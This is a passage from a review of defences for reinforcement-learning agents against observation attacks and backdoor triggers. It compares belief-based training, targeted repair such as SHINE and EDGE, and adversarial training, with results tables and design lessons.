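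The table compares the method with ordinary PPO training. The first attack uses the network's gradient to perturb each observation. The second, PA-AD, is a learned attacker that plans over many steps. Belaire and colleagues trained it against each agent after that agent had finished training.

| Task | PPO: no attack / gradient / PA-AD | Belief-based training: no attack / gradient / PA-AD |
|---|---|---|
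| HalfCheetah | 5,794 / −27 / −388 | 5,538 / 5,110 / 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 / 730 / 427 | 5,341 / 5,292 / 4,931 |
| Hopper | 4,128 / 128 / 167 | 3,766 / 3,465 / 2,580 |
| Ant | 5,620 / 1,844 / −121 | 5,580 / 4,418 / 3,205 |

The PA-AD results are impressive because that attacker could adapt to the defence. Some agents trained by a rival method, Protected, did better against PA-AD in three of the four tasks, but they adjust to the attacker over up to 800 complete runs. Belaire and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot crash repeatedly while it adapts.

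The main limitation is the assumption that the true state is close to the observed one. Adding 3 to a position reading could easily violate that assumption, so the corridor robot would still need a second sensor.

### Targeted repair or training against attacks everywhere?

Targeted repair changes the agent's response to a known trigger or at a few important steps, while adversarial training exposes it to attacks throughout. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of training, since otherwise one may do better just because it had more.

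Yu and colleagues say they gave direct retraining the same environment and training budget as SHINE. If so, SHINE's large lead in Breakout and Pong is evidence for targeted repair. But it is unclear whether the budget includes the search for the trigger, which took 4.8 of SHINE's 6.75 hours. Direct retraining also differs from the usual adversarial training because the agent meets only one attacker with one trigger.

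Yang and colleagues' comparison is also fairly well matched. Their agent and the ordinary Q-network had the same number of parameters, trained on the same interference, and stopped training at the target score or after 400 episodes. Their agent, which was given labels during training showing which observations were corrupted, did better. This suggests that locating corruption helps an agent learn, although the labels came from the simulator and would be much harder to get for real attacks.

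EDGE's repair experiment gave every explanation method ten replays per lost game, so it shows how much a better ranking of steps helps. EDGE beat the best alternative by about 1 percentage point in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, and had no advantage in Kick-And-Defend. The experiment had no baseline that chose steps at random, so the total benefit of locating critical steps could be larger than these margins.

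The main advantage of Xiong and colleagues' method is that it avoids training under live attack. They don't claim to match ATLA's training budget. Belaire and colleagues give some idea of how much data such training needs. One adversarial method needed 2 million frames in HalfCheetah, while two methods that train without a specific attacker needed less than 40% as many.

None of these comparisons directly shows whether an engineer should spend a fixed budget on located steps or on all of them. One could test this by retraining copies of the same agent from located steps, random steps and normal starting states, using the same number of frames for each. Each copy would then face the original attack and a new attacker trained against that copy.

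### Design lessons

Some changes to the system have good evidence behind them, while others are reasonable proposals that nobody in these studies has tested properly.

| Change | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Add independent sensors | Fawzi and colleagues proved how many corrupt sensors a linear system can tolerate, and a trusted position reference greatly reduced errors in simulated drones | Supported, mainly for conventional controllers |
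| Attack the repaired agent again | New adversaries beat both Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner and the defended versions of KataGo | Supported |
| Keep logs that allow exact replay | Changing one kind of decision showed why KataGo lost, and EDGE's repairs depended on replay | Supported for finding causes, only argued for as a way to prevent later failures |
| Store signed copies of sensor data | A difference between the sent and received data would reveal tampering | Only argued for |
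| Set alarm thresholds by the stakes at each step | Follows from the cost calculation | Only argued for |
| Choose a fallback that the attacker cannot exploit | Follows from the way alarms can be provoked | Only argued for |
| Retrain from states that an attack reached | *RICE* restarts from critical states, but for a different purpose | Only argued for |

These changes protect against different things. A second position sensor could keep the corridor robot from making the wrong turn, while training it to reverse would let it recover from a wrong turn, whatever the cause. But reversing would not help if the next attack sent the robot over an edge.
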